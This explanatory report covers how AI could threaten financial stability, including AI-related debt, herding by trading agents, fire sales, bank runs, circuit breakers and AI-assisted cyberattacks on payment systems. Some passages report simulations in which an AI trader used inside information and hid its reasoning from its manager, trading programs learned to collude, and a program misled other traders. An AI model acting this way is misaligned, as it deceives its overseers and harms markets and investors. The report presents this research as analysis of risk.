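Meta, for example, built its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture in which Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, owned 80%. This kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet. The project's bonds were rated A+, which indicates a low risk of default, but paid 6.58% interest. That is high for the rating and suggests that investors thought the bonds riskier than the rating agency did. Lichtenberg compared such arrangements with the vehicles Citigroup had used to keep assets off its books before the 2008 crisis. In December 2007, Citigroup had to take back $49 billion of those assets to prevent fire sales and downgrades.

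If AI earnings disappoint, the ECB expects a slower process in which the debt gradually appears on the technology companies' balance sheets and their credit ratings fall. Unlike Citigroup, Meta makes large profits from advertising and has no depositors who can withdraw their money overnight. Smaller developers are more fragile because they may have borrowed most of the cost of a data centre and have only one tenant.

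Another worry is circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and the developer appears to be growing fast, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Nvidia owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Alphabet and Amazon have reported income from the rising value of their stakes in Anthropic. The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote in the Review that such deals make "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The deals also tie the companies together, so a fall in demand from outside customers would hit several of them at once.

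European investors are exposed mainly through shares. The ECB found in May that investment funds are by far the largest euro area holders of highly valued shares, and the AI boom has drawn their money towards American technology companies. Most of these funds let investors withdraw at short notice. If many investors withdrew after a crash, the funds would have to sell assets quickly, probably including European shares and bonds. The November Review found that leverage and pressure from withdrawals were both increasing among investment funds.

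Europeans also lend to the technology companies directly, since large cloud companies have begun to sell bonds in euros. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November, Lagarde (2026) addressed whether AI companies are crowding out other borrowers. She wrote that investors had absorbed the bonds smoothly, with only a slight, temporary effect on similar corporate bonds and no significant effect on government borrowing costs. She expected AI companies to issue much more of this debt in the coming years. Her letter is reassuring about crowding out, but European investors could still lose money on the bonds they buy.

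The ECB judged that euro area banks had little direct exposure to AI-related assets and plenty of capital and cash. It was more worried about their close links with investment funds and other non-banks, through which losses could still reach them. In 2008, banks themselves held much of the bad debt. This difference makes a repeat of that crisis less likely, though supervisors know less about private credit funds than about banks.

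Governments and central banks would have less room to respond than in the past. Central banks cut interest rates quickly after both earlier crashes, but in late 2026 they were raising them because higher energy prices had pushed up inflation. Public debt was near its post-war highs in many countries, according to Hernández de Cos. France's long-term borrowing costs briefly passed 5% in October for the first time in more than twenty years, according to *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (潇湘, 2026), a Chinese account of the ECB's warning. Higher interest rates could also trigger the fall by themselves, because they make data centres more expensive to finance and distant profits worth less today.

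### Whether it is a bubble

Adrian told the Sintra conference that the boom did not look like a classic bubble so far. Earlier in the year, S&P 500 valuations had been higher than in about 95% of past periods, but they had since fallen to around the 80th percentile, partly because profits had exceeded expectations. Investors were also still distinguishing between companies, bidding up some chipmakers while selling shares in many software companies whose products AI might replace. He argued that in a bubble, one would expect prices to rise indiscriminately.

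A weakness of this argument is that circular deals can raise the profits that make the shares look reasonably priced. A chipmaker can sustain its earnings only if its customers can keep paying, and many of those customers depend on further investment or loans. Adrian did stress that what matters is whether the profits last.

ECB economists were more pessimistic in August. In a post on the ECB's blog, they compared share prices with average profits over the previous ten years, to smooth out good and bad years. By this measure, American shares were close to their historic highs, and the economists thought a correction likely, according to Politis' *ECB Economists Say AI Stock Market Correction Is Likely*. They said its timing was impossible to predict. They also allowed that AI might be transformative enough to justify higher prices, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Their disagreement with Adrian probably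 comes partly from the measure. A ten-year average gives little weight to the recent jump in profits, so shares look expensive whenever profits have grown quickly, whether or not the growth will last.

The BIS has become more concerned over the year. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues called the risks to financial stability moderate, but noted that share prices had risen far beyond what debt markets implied. In June, Hernández de Cos listed AI exuberance among four main pressure points for the world economy and warned that a sudden reassessment of credit risk could be disruptive.

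Lagarde's position has changed little since Venice, although some headlines suggested otherwise. On 28 September she told the European Parliament's economic committee that the debt of AI companies posed risks to markets. Torbidoni (2026), in *Lagarde mette in guardia dalla 'bolla' dell'IA*, described this as a warning about a "bubble". Lagarde also told the committee that rapid and widespread use of AI could raise productivity by 0.3 to 0.4% a year over a decade. That would add up to a substantial gain of about 3 to 4% after ten years, but competition might pass most of the benefit to the users of AI and leave little for the companies that built the data centres.

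In November, il Giornale quoted Lagarde as saying, "At the ECB we do not call it a bubble", though its headline had her making the stronger claim that AI is "not a bubble". She added that valuations were very ambitious and could fall. The Review published the same week said that the rapid move to debt "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles". Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reported that the ECB also warned that a wave of large companies going public could be a sign of late-stage exuberance.

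Whether AI is a bubble may not matter much for financial stability, because even a fairly priced share can be likely to fall sharply. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of being worth €1,000 a share and a 90% chance of being worth €20. A fair price is €118, but there is a 90% chance that the share will lose 83% of its value. If it does, someone who bought it with savings will bear the loss themselves, but a lender who accepted it as security for a €60 loan will lose up to €40. If many leveraged lenders have made similar loans, their losses may cause a crisis.

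In her November remarks, Lagarde said there had already been "a significant correction" in prices over the previous few weeks. It had not caused a crisis, which suggests that the people who lost money could mostly afford the losses. But leveraged investors can often survive a moderate fall and then fail in a slightly larger one, so the correction is weak evidence of what a crash on the scale of 2000 would do.

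## How AI in trading and banking could amplify a shock

A financial shock can start with a war, a failed bank or the kind of fall in AI shares that Lagarde described in Venice. Banks and funds that use AI to lend and trade could then make the damage worse. Many of their systems might sell the same assets at once, or sell too fast for anyone to intervene. Trading systems might learn to collude, and AI agents might empty a bank of its deposits within hours. Few firms yet let AI move money without approval, so most of the evidence comes from theory and simulations. Quite a lot of it suggests that AI could make markets calmer.

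### What AI does in finance now

Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI, the kind that produces text or computer code, according to *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), a Brussels Times report on Lagarde's October speech. Seven in ten EU securities firms expect to invest more in AI. But in a survey this year, only 5% of asset managers said they let AI recommend investments or trade with full or partial autonomy.

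Lenders have used statistical models for decades to judge who will repay. In his Sintra speech, Adrian said that banks now describe generative AI as a tool that helps loan officers process information and spot patterns more efficiently. He expected more lending decisions to become automated, and he wondered how the systems would perform in a downturn. A model trained on years with few defaults may reject far too many borrowers once defaults rise. If many banks use similar models, a company that one bank turns down will have trouble borrowing anywhere.

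Computer models already account for a large share of trading in shares, currencies and the most heavily traded government bonds. Adrian said that generative AI makes it faster to write and test new strategies, and also to withdraw them. At the same conference, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She warned that this could change quickly.

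Treasury departments manage the cash that a bank or company needs from day to day. AI can help them forecast payments and decide how much to keep in reserve. A bad forecast could leave a solvent bank unable to pay what it owes that day.

Consumers mostly ask AI agents for recommendations and then make the payment themselves, according to Breeden, but technology and payment companies are working to automate the payment too. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an AI financial manager from the Chinese payments company Ant Group and apps from the American firm Intuit that run inside ChatGPT.

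### Similar models making the same trade

Herding means that many market participants make the same trade at the same time. In September 2024, Lagarde raised the possibility that AI would increase herding, according to MNI's *Macropru Policy To Evolve As AI Grows*. Firms that build their trading systems on the same few AI models and give them the same news may get the same advice.

Markets normally rely on people making different mistakes. If *n* funds each misjudge an asset's value by a typical error (standard deviation) of *σ*, and the errors of any two funds have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of their average judgement is *σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). With 100 funds and a typical error of 10%, the average is off by only about 1% if the errors are unrelated. If the correlation is 0.5, it is off by about 7%, and adding another thousand funds would barely reduce the error. *Decorrelating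 the Advice Layer* (2026) notes a similar argument by Nagaraj and Lee that when funds share the same underlying models, the shared risk remains however many funds there are.

Borrowing turns a shared reaction into a fire sale. Suppose a fund like the one in the earlier example has €100 million in assets and €10 million in equity. If prices fall 2%, it has €98 million in assets and €8 million in equity, so its leverage rises from 10 to 12.25. If its model is instructed to bring leverage back to 10, the fund can hold only €80 million in assets, so it must sell €18 million, nine times its loss.

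The effect on prices depends on how many other funds do the same. If every €1 billion of forced sales lowers prices by another 1%, one fund's sale lowers them by less than 0.02%, too little to notice. But if 100 identical funds use the same model, they sell €1.8 billion between them and prices fall by another 1.8%. Each fund then loses a further €1.44 million and has to sell another €13 million, which lowers prices by another 1.3%. Each round of sales is smaller than the last, and they eventually fade out.

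| Funds using the model | Total forced sales | Total fall in prices, including the first 2% | Equity left in each fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €18 million | 2.0% | €8.0 million |
| 50 | €1.4 billion | 3.3% | €6.9 million |
| 100 | €4.6 billion | 6.4% | €4.9 million |

Doubling the number of funds from 50 to 100 more than triples the damage from forced selling, from 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points. Each fund loses a fifth of its equity in the original shock. With 100 funds, the total loss including forced selling is half of their equity.

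These effects can occur without AI. In August 2007, several American hedge funds that used computers to choose shares took heavy losses within a few days, while the overall stock market moved little. The funds had separately built similar portfolios, and the usual explanation is that forced sales by one or more of them hurt the others. AI would make such episodes worse if it led more funds to hold the same portfolios and follow the same selling rules, but milder if some AI systems at funds without debt identified shares that had fallen too far and bought them.

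### Experiments on herding

The best-known experiment suggests that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, herd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic study of financial professionals, using language models instead of people. In such experiments, each participant gets a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees how others have traded, and decides what to do. A participant who ignores their own hint and follows the others has joined a "cascade".

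The AI models followed their private hints 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Cascades made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

When told to maximize profit, however, the models began to join profitable cascades. Following others can be rational, since ten earlier buyers may know something. The models still passed up most of the profitable cascades, and they also joined more unprofitable ones. This version is probably more relevant to real markets, because an investment firm will set up its AI to make money.

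The experiment also leaves out the main causes of a fire sale. The hints differed by design, whereas funds using the same model and news feed may have no independent information. An agent that never imitates others will still sell €18 million of assets if its leverage limit requires it. Haoyang Liu of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who discussed the paper at a conference, noted that in theory AI could increase or reduce herding. Liu's slides also treat the effect of herding on stability as uncertain.

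*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a trading game that usually produces bubbles and crashes when people play it. The models mostly kept prices close to the asset's real value. Their final portfolios also varied less in value than people's, which suggests they used more similar strategies. Similar strategies are harmless while they work, but models that use them are likely to fail together.

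*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) ran an auction market with fourteen advanced models and found other human weaknesses. The models predicted that recent price rises would continue, and they tended to sell shares that had gained while holding on to those that had lost. Different instructions could change these habits. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that behaviour varied widely between models, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

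An experiment in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) had a more encouraging result than the title suggests. It simulated a market for a single asset with three kinds of participants: language models, "noise traders" who bought and sold at random, and a market maker, a dealer who stands ready to trade with everyone. Each run used one family of models, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. As the models replaced more of the noise traders, prices followed the asset's real value more closely. So traders who all think alike can stabilize a market if they are right. But random trading is easy to improve on, and the models could tell accurately how far the price was from the real value, whereas in a crisis usually nobody knows what the assets are worth.

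*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey from November, describes contrary results. In one simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents, optimism spread among them and grew into self-fulfilling bubbles. Another study found that models copied analysts' ratings when the material they were given included them. If thousands of AI advisers read the same downgrade on the same morning, this copying could matter more than any tendency to imitate other traders.

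Economists have long measured herding among human fund managers by checking whether they take the same side of a trade more often than chance would explain. None of the studies in the survey had applied such a measure to AI agents in live trading. So far, the laboratory results mainly show that herding depends on the model, its instructions and the information it gets.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that having firms use different models would not be enough to keep their AI agents from acting alike, because even very different models can do so if each follows what the others are doing. It proposes dividing agents into groups that do not all respond to the same environment, and designing them so that they do not follow one another more closely under stress.

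### Reactions faster than people can intervene

Automated trading has already caused a brief crash. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A program had been selling a large number of futures (contracts on the future value of an index) while other programs passed the same contracts back and forth. Futures prices stopped falling after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds.

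This "flash crash" did not become a financial crisis, mainly because prices recovered the same afternoon, so lenders had little time to demand their money back and few funds had to sell at the bottom. Speed is more dangerous when the losses are real. In March 2008, American authorities used a weekend to arrange the sale of Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. If its lenders and customers had all been able to pull out within an hour on a Thursday, the authorities would not have had that weekend to arrange a sale.

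Adrian worried that high-speed trading would spread from shares and currencies to markets with fewer buyers. A holder of corporate bonds may need hours to find a buyer at a fair price. If AI agents all try to sell such bonds within seconds, the price could fall far before anyone has time to judge whether the bonds are cheap.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada set out a theory of how AI could change crises. It starts from the observation that banks pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and care about survival on the remaining day. When a shock hits, each bank has to decide whether to stay in the market, perhaps buying at low prices, or to sell and hoard cash.

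The right choice depends on what the others do. If they stay, a bank that sells in a hurry loses money for nothing. If they run, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may fail. Running therefore becomes more attractive when others run, which economists call a strategic complementarity. Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) reported a study's warning that AI would probably strengthen such complementarities, as firms all adopt the best available methods of managing risk.

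Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI will make decisions much faster than people. If the systems judge a shock to be manageable, they buy early and stop prices from falling further, which prevents a panic that might have grown for days. If they expect a crisis, they all try to get out at once, and a process that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours. On this theory, AI might make small disturbances milder but the worst crises more severe.

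If that is right, years of calm markets would be poor evidence that AI is safe. The danger could also exist even if the encouraging experiments are correct, since few of them put the agents' survival at stake. AI also has little data on crises to learn from, because serious ones are rare and each differs from the last.

The theory has not really been tested, and it assumes that banks will give AI authority over very large sums, which few have done. Banks might leave decisions about such sums to senior managers. But waiting for a manager's approval puts a bank at a disadvantage if its competitors do not wait, so the pressure to delegate would be greatest in the markets where speed matters most. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to prepare by building their own AI systems that can communicate with banks' systems, and by setting up emergency lending that starts automatically.

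### Trading systems that learn to collude

A trader with private information has a reason to buy less of an undervalued share, because buying a lot raises the price and shrinks the remaining profit. Several such traders could earn more in total if they all held back, but each would be tempted to buy more. People usually need an agreement to hold back together, and such agreements are illegal.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading programs can learn to hold back without any agreement or communication. In their basic simulation, two programs know an asset's true value and trade repeatedly in a market with noise traders, investors who pay little attention to information, and a market maker who sets the price. The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and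 error from rewards. Each keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable every possible trade is in every situation. After a trade, it updates the entry:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best estimate for the next situation)

Dou and colleagues set *α*, the weight on new experience, at 0.01 and *ρ*, the weight on future profits, at 0.95. At first the programs often try trades at random, but over time they rely more and more on whatever has worked.

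Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 independent simulations for each set of market conditions and scored the programs' profits on a scale from 0 (normal competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel). For example, if competing traders would earn 100 and a cartel 120, a profit of 115 would score 0.75. On average, the programs earned more than they would have under normal competition at every level of random trading. Profits were highest when there was either very little random trading or a great deal.

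When there was little random trading and many investors gave little attention to information, the programs learned to deter each other from trading too much. An unexpected price suggests that the other program has done so, and the programs respond by trading aggressively themselves. This reduces everyone's profits, so neither program gains by cheating. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

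When there is a lot of random trading, prices reveal too little for such threats to work, but the programs still end up holding back because of what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program tries a large trade and loses heavily through bad luck. It lowers its estimate of the trade's profit and stops making the trade, so the estimate is never corrected, even though the trade is profitable on average. If the program is lucky instead, it repeats the trade until its estimate becomes realistic, so only bad luck has a lasting effect. Profits vary most on large trades, so the programs tend to abandon them.

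The programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds of trading before their behavior stabilized. A real market would change long before that, although firms could train the programs in a simulator first. The programs also used the same algorithm with the same settings, and in the theoretical model collusion weakens as the number of informed traders grows. But Dou and colleagues deliberately used very simple programs, and when they gave the programs more information about past trading, the collusion based on threats became stronger.

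Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. His objection is reasonable as a point of law, and it shows why regulators might struggle to prosecute anyone. It matters less for financial stability, because prices contain less information and liquidity falls whatever the behaviour is called.

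Collusion is unlikely to start a crisis, but by lowering liquidity it could leave a market much less able to absorb one. In the fire-sale example with 100 funds, each €1 billion of sales lowered prices by 1%. If the market were less liquid and each €1 billion lowered prices by 1.5%, the total fall would be 11.5% instead of 6.4%.

AI systems could also learn to manipulate other traders. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on an artificial social network. The program learned to mislead a trader that followed the network's mood, and raised its own profit by about 50%. Adrian said authorities may struggle to detect such conduct because strategies can change quickly and are hard to monitor in real time.

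### AI agents and bank runs

Bank runs were already becoming faster without AI agents. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from the American lender Silicon Valley Bank, and they asked for another $100 billion the next day, together more than four-fifths of its deposits. Many of the customers were technology companies that had heard the same warnings from the same investors, and most of their money was above the deposit insurance limit.

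Europe's payment system would allow an even faster run. Since October 2025, euro area banks have had to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. Depositors themselves still slow a run down, because most are asleep, busy or reluctant to open another account.

An AI agent has none of these limitations. If a company has €1 million at one bank, EU deposit insurance covers only €100,000 of it. With a 1% chance that the bank will fail and the company will lose a tenth of the uninsured €900,000, the expected loss is €900. A busy finance director may well ignore that, but if an agent can move the money in seconds for free, there is no reason to leave it there. Agents could therefore react to much weaker signs of trouble than people do.

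AI agents could drain a bank's cash without controlling most of its deposits. Suppose a bank has €100 billion in deposits and €20 billion in cash and assets that it can sell immediately. If agents manage 30% of the deposits and move all of that money out, the bank runs out of cash when two-thirds of the transfers have gone through. The owners of the other 70% may not have heard the rumour by then. The bank could borrow from the central bank against its loans and bonds, but Silicon Valley Bank failed partly because it could not arrange enough of this borrowing in time.

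Agents could also make runs less likely. They could spread a customer's money across several banks before any trouble starts, so that deposit insurance covers all of it and nobody has a reason to run. An agent could read a bank's accounts and conclude that a rumour is false. If many agents predict that the others will stay, they may all stay. The outcome would depend a lot on whether developers tell agents to protect each customer whatever the consequences or to ignore small risks.

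*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulates depositors with a language model. The model receives a depositor's tolerance for risk, the bank's cash and long-term assets, an estimate of the bank's chance of failure, and posts from other depositors, then outputs the depositor's next action. This is useful for studying how fear spreads through social networks, but less so for predicting what AI agents would do with real deposits. The model is instructed to imitate a depositor "during a possible bank run" and told that the deposits are uninsured, which may well make it more likely to withdraw.

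### The ESRB report and Lagarde's October speech

Lagarde chairs the European Systemic Risk Board. In *AI and systemic risk*, a report for the board's scientific advisory committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) argue that AI mostly worsens existing weaknesses in the financial system. They match features of AI, such as its speed, its opacity and the similarity of models, with familiar sources of systemic risk, such as leverage, assets that many firms hold in common, and funds that promise quick withdrawals. For instance, similar models are a much bigger problem when the firms using them have borrowed heavily.

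This approach has a practical advantage, because authorities already have tools to address leverage and liquidity shortages. The report suggests adjusting banks' capital and liquidity requirements, improving the safeguards that halt trading, and updating the rules on market abuse. It also proposes that AI providers and users bear some of the losses they cause. The report explains how AI could amplify a crisis but does not measure how likely that is, and the experiments on herding leave the direction of some effects uncertain.

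In *Where AI risks meet*, her opening speech at the ESRB's tenth annual conference on 1 October, Lagarde drew on the committee's warning about similar models. She began with Stephen Hawking's description of the future as a race between the growing power of technology and our wisdom in using it, Anadolu Ajansı reported. She said most uses of AI in finance still involved limited autonomy, but agents were beginning to take on more discretion, both in trading strategies and in finding weaknesses in the systems that trading depends on.

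Lagarde pointed to two pieces of research on the risks in markets. In one simulation, an AI model acting as a trader used inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. In other simulations, trading programs learned to collude without communicating, as in the work of Dou and colleagues. Both concern misconduct more than crises, but they suggest that a firm may not know what its own AI is doing.

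Lagarde said the latest models had completed all 32 steps of a simulated cyberattack, which models from late 2025 could only partly complete. The ESRB has warned that the time between the first use of a software flaw and widespread automated attacks could shrink from weeks to hours.

Her geopolitical example was from June, when a US export-control directive on two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, abruptly cutting off Europe. The Brussels Times reports that access to one model returned some weeks later, while the other remained available only to organizations that the US administration had vetted.

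Press accounts describe the three risks separately, but the title of the speech suggests that they interact. In one possible scenario, a conflict leads to another export ban. European banks lose the models they use to find and fix flaws in their software, while attackers keep using a stolen model or one that anyone can download. An attack then disables a large bank's payments and corrupts market data. Trading agents at many funds react to the strange prices in the same way, by selling or withdrawing from the market, and the banks' staff are too busy restoring their systems to find out why.

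Such a chain of events can be much more likely if the events share a cause than if they are independent. Suppose an export ban, a serious attack and a market shock each have a 5% chance of happening in a given year. If they are unrelated, all three will happen in the same year once in 8,000 years on average. But if the ban comes with a conflict in which the other two each have a 50% chance, that rises to once in 80 years. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone responsible for the whole system would worry about the combination.

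Lagarde wanted authorities to make sure that firms can respond in time and work together when an attack could spread. She praised the EU's AI Act, which sets rules according to risk, but said that dealing with increasingly powerful frontier models would require global cooperation. She cited the Cold War as a precedent, when the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, limited their nuclear arsenals and worked to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. She said it would be short-sighted for the United States to see a global agreement merely as a way to slow it down.

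### Circuit breakers and kill switches

In her Sintra speech, Breeden asked whether markets need new safeguards that could restrict or halt all trading if faulty AI models cause a "market meltdown". She compared them to circuit breakers and kill switches. A circuit breaker pauses trading after a large price move, which gives people time to find out what has happened. A kill switch shuts down a trading system. EU rules already require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their orders at once, but a switch for AI trading across the whole market would be new.

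A five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in futures during the flash crash, which is a good argument for circuit breakers. They also work when nobody knows why prices are falling, which is valuable if AI could create problems that central bankers cannot yet imagine. According to Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026), the consensus among central bankers at Sintra was that it could.

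But a halt can cause the panic it is meant to prevent, because traders who expect one will rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall in a major share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The 7% limit closed the market twice within four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities then suspended the circuit breaker. AI agents could learn to anticipate a halt more precisely than people can, which would make the rush worse.

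Adrian objected that these tools may work poorly in private or fragmented markets. An exchange can halt all trading in a share, but it cannot halt a bond trade that two firms make directly with each other. An agent that cannot sell its shares during a halt may also sell other assets, spreading the fall to a market without safeguards.

A kill switch for AI would also remove buyers along with sellers. If AI systems provide much of the market's liquidity, switching them off could leave nobody to trade with, and firms could be stuck with half-finished trades that expose them to large losses. Someone would have to decide within seconds which systems count as AI. A switch for each firm may be safer than one for the whole market, because a fault in one firm's model would not justify shutting down everyone else's.

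Breeden also asked whether developers could build public goals into the agents, for example by making them give some weight to market stability as well as profit. That would avoid the rush before a halt, but firms whose agents held back in a panic might lose money to those whose agents did not, so such goals would probably have to be compulsory. She doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does. The Bank of England is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

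## How an AI-assisted cyberattack could become a crisis

Criminals and foreign governments constantly attack banks, but these attacks have almost never threatened the financial system. An attack endangers other banks when it stops a service they depend on, above all payments, for longer than they can manage without it. AI could make that more likely by helping attackers find weaknesses faster and strike many institutions at once. There is strong evidence of what AI models can do in tests, but much less evidence of how attackers have used them.

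### Why most attacks stay small

Most attackers want money or data. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) describes a 2016 theft in which fraudulent payment messages moved more than $100 million out of an account that Bangladesh's central bank held in New York. A bank with a yearly profit of €5 billion earns about that much in a week. The theft of customer records can damage a bank's reputation and force it to pay compensation, but it doesn't stop the bank's payments.

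Attacks that disable a bank's systems or corrupt its records are more dangerous. A bank whose systems are down cannot pay anyone. A bank with corrupted records may not know how much it owes or to whom. It has to rebuild the records before it can safely pay, because payments between banks are usually final.

Even these attacks have mostly stayed local. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) gives several reasons. Attacks rarely succeed or overlap, advanced ones take a lot of time and money, and few attackers aim at the financial system as a whole. Criminals also need working banks to move what they steal.

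For an attack to cause a crisis, several safeguards have to fail together. Suppose attackers disable a large bank's system for sending payments, and the backup has the same flaw. Wages, invoice payments and repayments to other banks do not arrive. Those banks run short of cash, even though they have made no bad loans, and hold back their own payments to protect themselves. The shortage then spreads to banks that had no dealings with the first one. Customers notice missing wages or hear that balances are wrong, and some withdraw their money. Banks that need cash sell assets, perhaps quickly and at steep discounts.

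The danger is greatest when the target is a payment, clearing or settlement system, because often no other system can take over its work.

An attack can also hinder a bank run. If a bank's systems are down, customers cannot withdraw, so nobody gains by being first in the queue. But Eisenbach and colleagues point out that customers who don't know which banks the attackers have reached can still withdraw from healthy ones.

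### A bank that receives money but cannot send it

Banks pay each other with reserves, the money they hold in accounts at the central bank. Suppose Bank A normally receives €20 billion a day and sends out €20 billion, €5 billion to each of four other banks. One morning an attack leaves it unable to send payments. The other banks keep paying it, because a payment goes through when the central bank receives the sender's instruction, even if the recipient's computers are down. By the evening, Bank A has €20 billion more than usual and each of the others has €5 billion less.

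If Bank B normally ends the day with €8 billion, it now has €3 billion. After a second day like this, it would be €2 billion short of what it has to pay. Nobody has lost any money, since Bank A still owes the missing payments and can make them once its systems work. Until then, though, the €20 billion is unavailable.

Eisenbach and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested how far such a shortage would spread in the United States. They used records from 2018 of payments through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, which carried about $2.8 trillion a day. For each day of the year, they deleted every payment sent by one of the five most active banks, left all other payments unchanged and recalculated the other banks' reserves. They counted a bank as impaired if

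closing reserves < average over the previous 30 days − 2 × standard deviation

If Bank B's reserves averaged €8 billion with a standard deviation of €1 billion, the threshold would be €6 billion, so the bank would count as impaired with €3 billion.

When one large bank failed to pay, on average only 6% of the other banks were impaired, but those banks held about 38% of bank assets. *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), the version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, gives a lower estimate of 31% of the network. The share of assets is so much larger because the biggest banks mostly pay one another. The five most active banks sent almost half of all payments.

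The other detailed results come from the working paper. They show that the damage depends heavily on three things:

- **Timing.** An attack on a day when payments are seasonally high did about 11% more damage than on an average day. On the worst day for each bank it did 63% more, though an attacker would need inside knowledge of the whole network to pick that day.
- **Duration.** The average shortage of reserves grew from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth.
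- **The number of banks hit at once.** On 9% of days, a group of small American banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, could impair at least one of the largest banks if they all stopped paying. When the researchers instead disabled every bank that used the same major service provider, banks with an average of 60% of assets became impaired.

Eisenbach and colleagues also let banks respond to the shortage by holding back payments. This barely increased the number of impaired banks, because a bank that stops paying keeps its own cash while leaving others short. But the withheld payments could total more than 2.5 times the country's daily GDP. These delays can hurt customers even when their bank has enough reserves, for example by causing a house purchase to fall through.

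These figures estimate the effects of a successful attack, not its likelihood. An impaired bank can be far from bankrupt, as Bank B is with its remaining €3 billion. The simulations also leave out the Federal Reserve, which could lend to the banks that were short. American banks held about $1.8 trillion in reserves at the end of 2018, so the shortage would have been less than a tenth of the total on the first day but more than half by the fifth. The euro area has a different payment network, so the percentages may not apply there, but the shortage should spread in much the same way.

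### How earlier disruptions ended

Something close to the Bank A example happened in November 1985. A software fault left the Bank of New York unable to deliver government bonds it had already paid for, so it could not collect the money from the buyers. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight. The bank fixed the fault and repaid the loan, and the main cost was the interest.

A real attack caused a similar problem in November 2023. Criminals used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against the New York brokerage of ICBC, China's largest bank. The brokerage could not settle trades in American government bonds normally and temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, formerly the Bank of New York. Its staff sent trade details by messenger on a USB stick, and its parent company provided enough money to cover the debt. Other firms moved their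 trades elsewhere.

Finastra, which provides payment services to banks, contained an apparent ransomware attack in March 2020 by disconnecting its own servers, according to Eisenbach and colleagues. This left some customers without access to payments. Disconnecting was probably the right decision for one provider with a limited number of affected customers, but a central bank could not disconnect the main payment system for long without causing the shortage it wanted to prevent.

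TARGET, the system the euro area's central banks use to settle large payments and securities trades, was down for much of 27 February 2025 because of an accidental hardware fault. The operators restored it and kept it open late to clear the backlog. The IMF paper *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) cites the outage as evidence that operational problems can spread to core markets. Some payments arrived late, but few people had reason to think their money was gone.

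In all four cases, only one institution or system failed, it was back within days, and someone else could supply the missing money or do the missing work. Lenders also had good reason to believe the victim was solvent. An attacker who wants to cause a crisis would try to remove these advantages, for example by hitting several banks together or corrupting the backups. Central bank loans can replace cash that is stuck, but they cannot help a bank work out which of its records are correct. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that in such a case the authorities might have to close banks temporarily while they recover.

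### What changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Adrian and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own tests, it found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One of them was 27 years old. On a test of turning browser flaws into working attacks, Mythos scored 84%, compared with 15.2% for the best earlier model.

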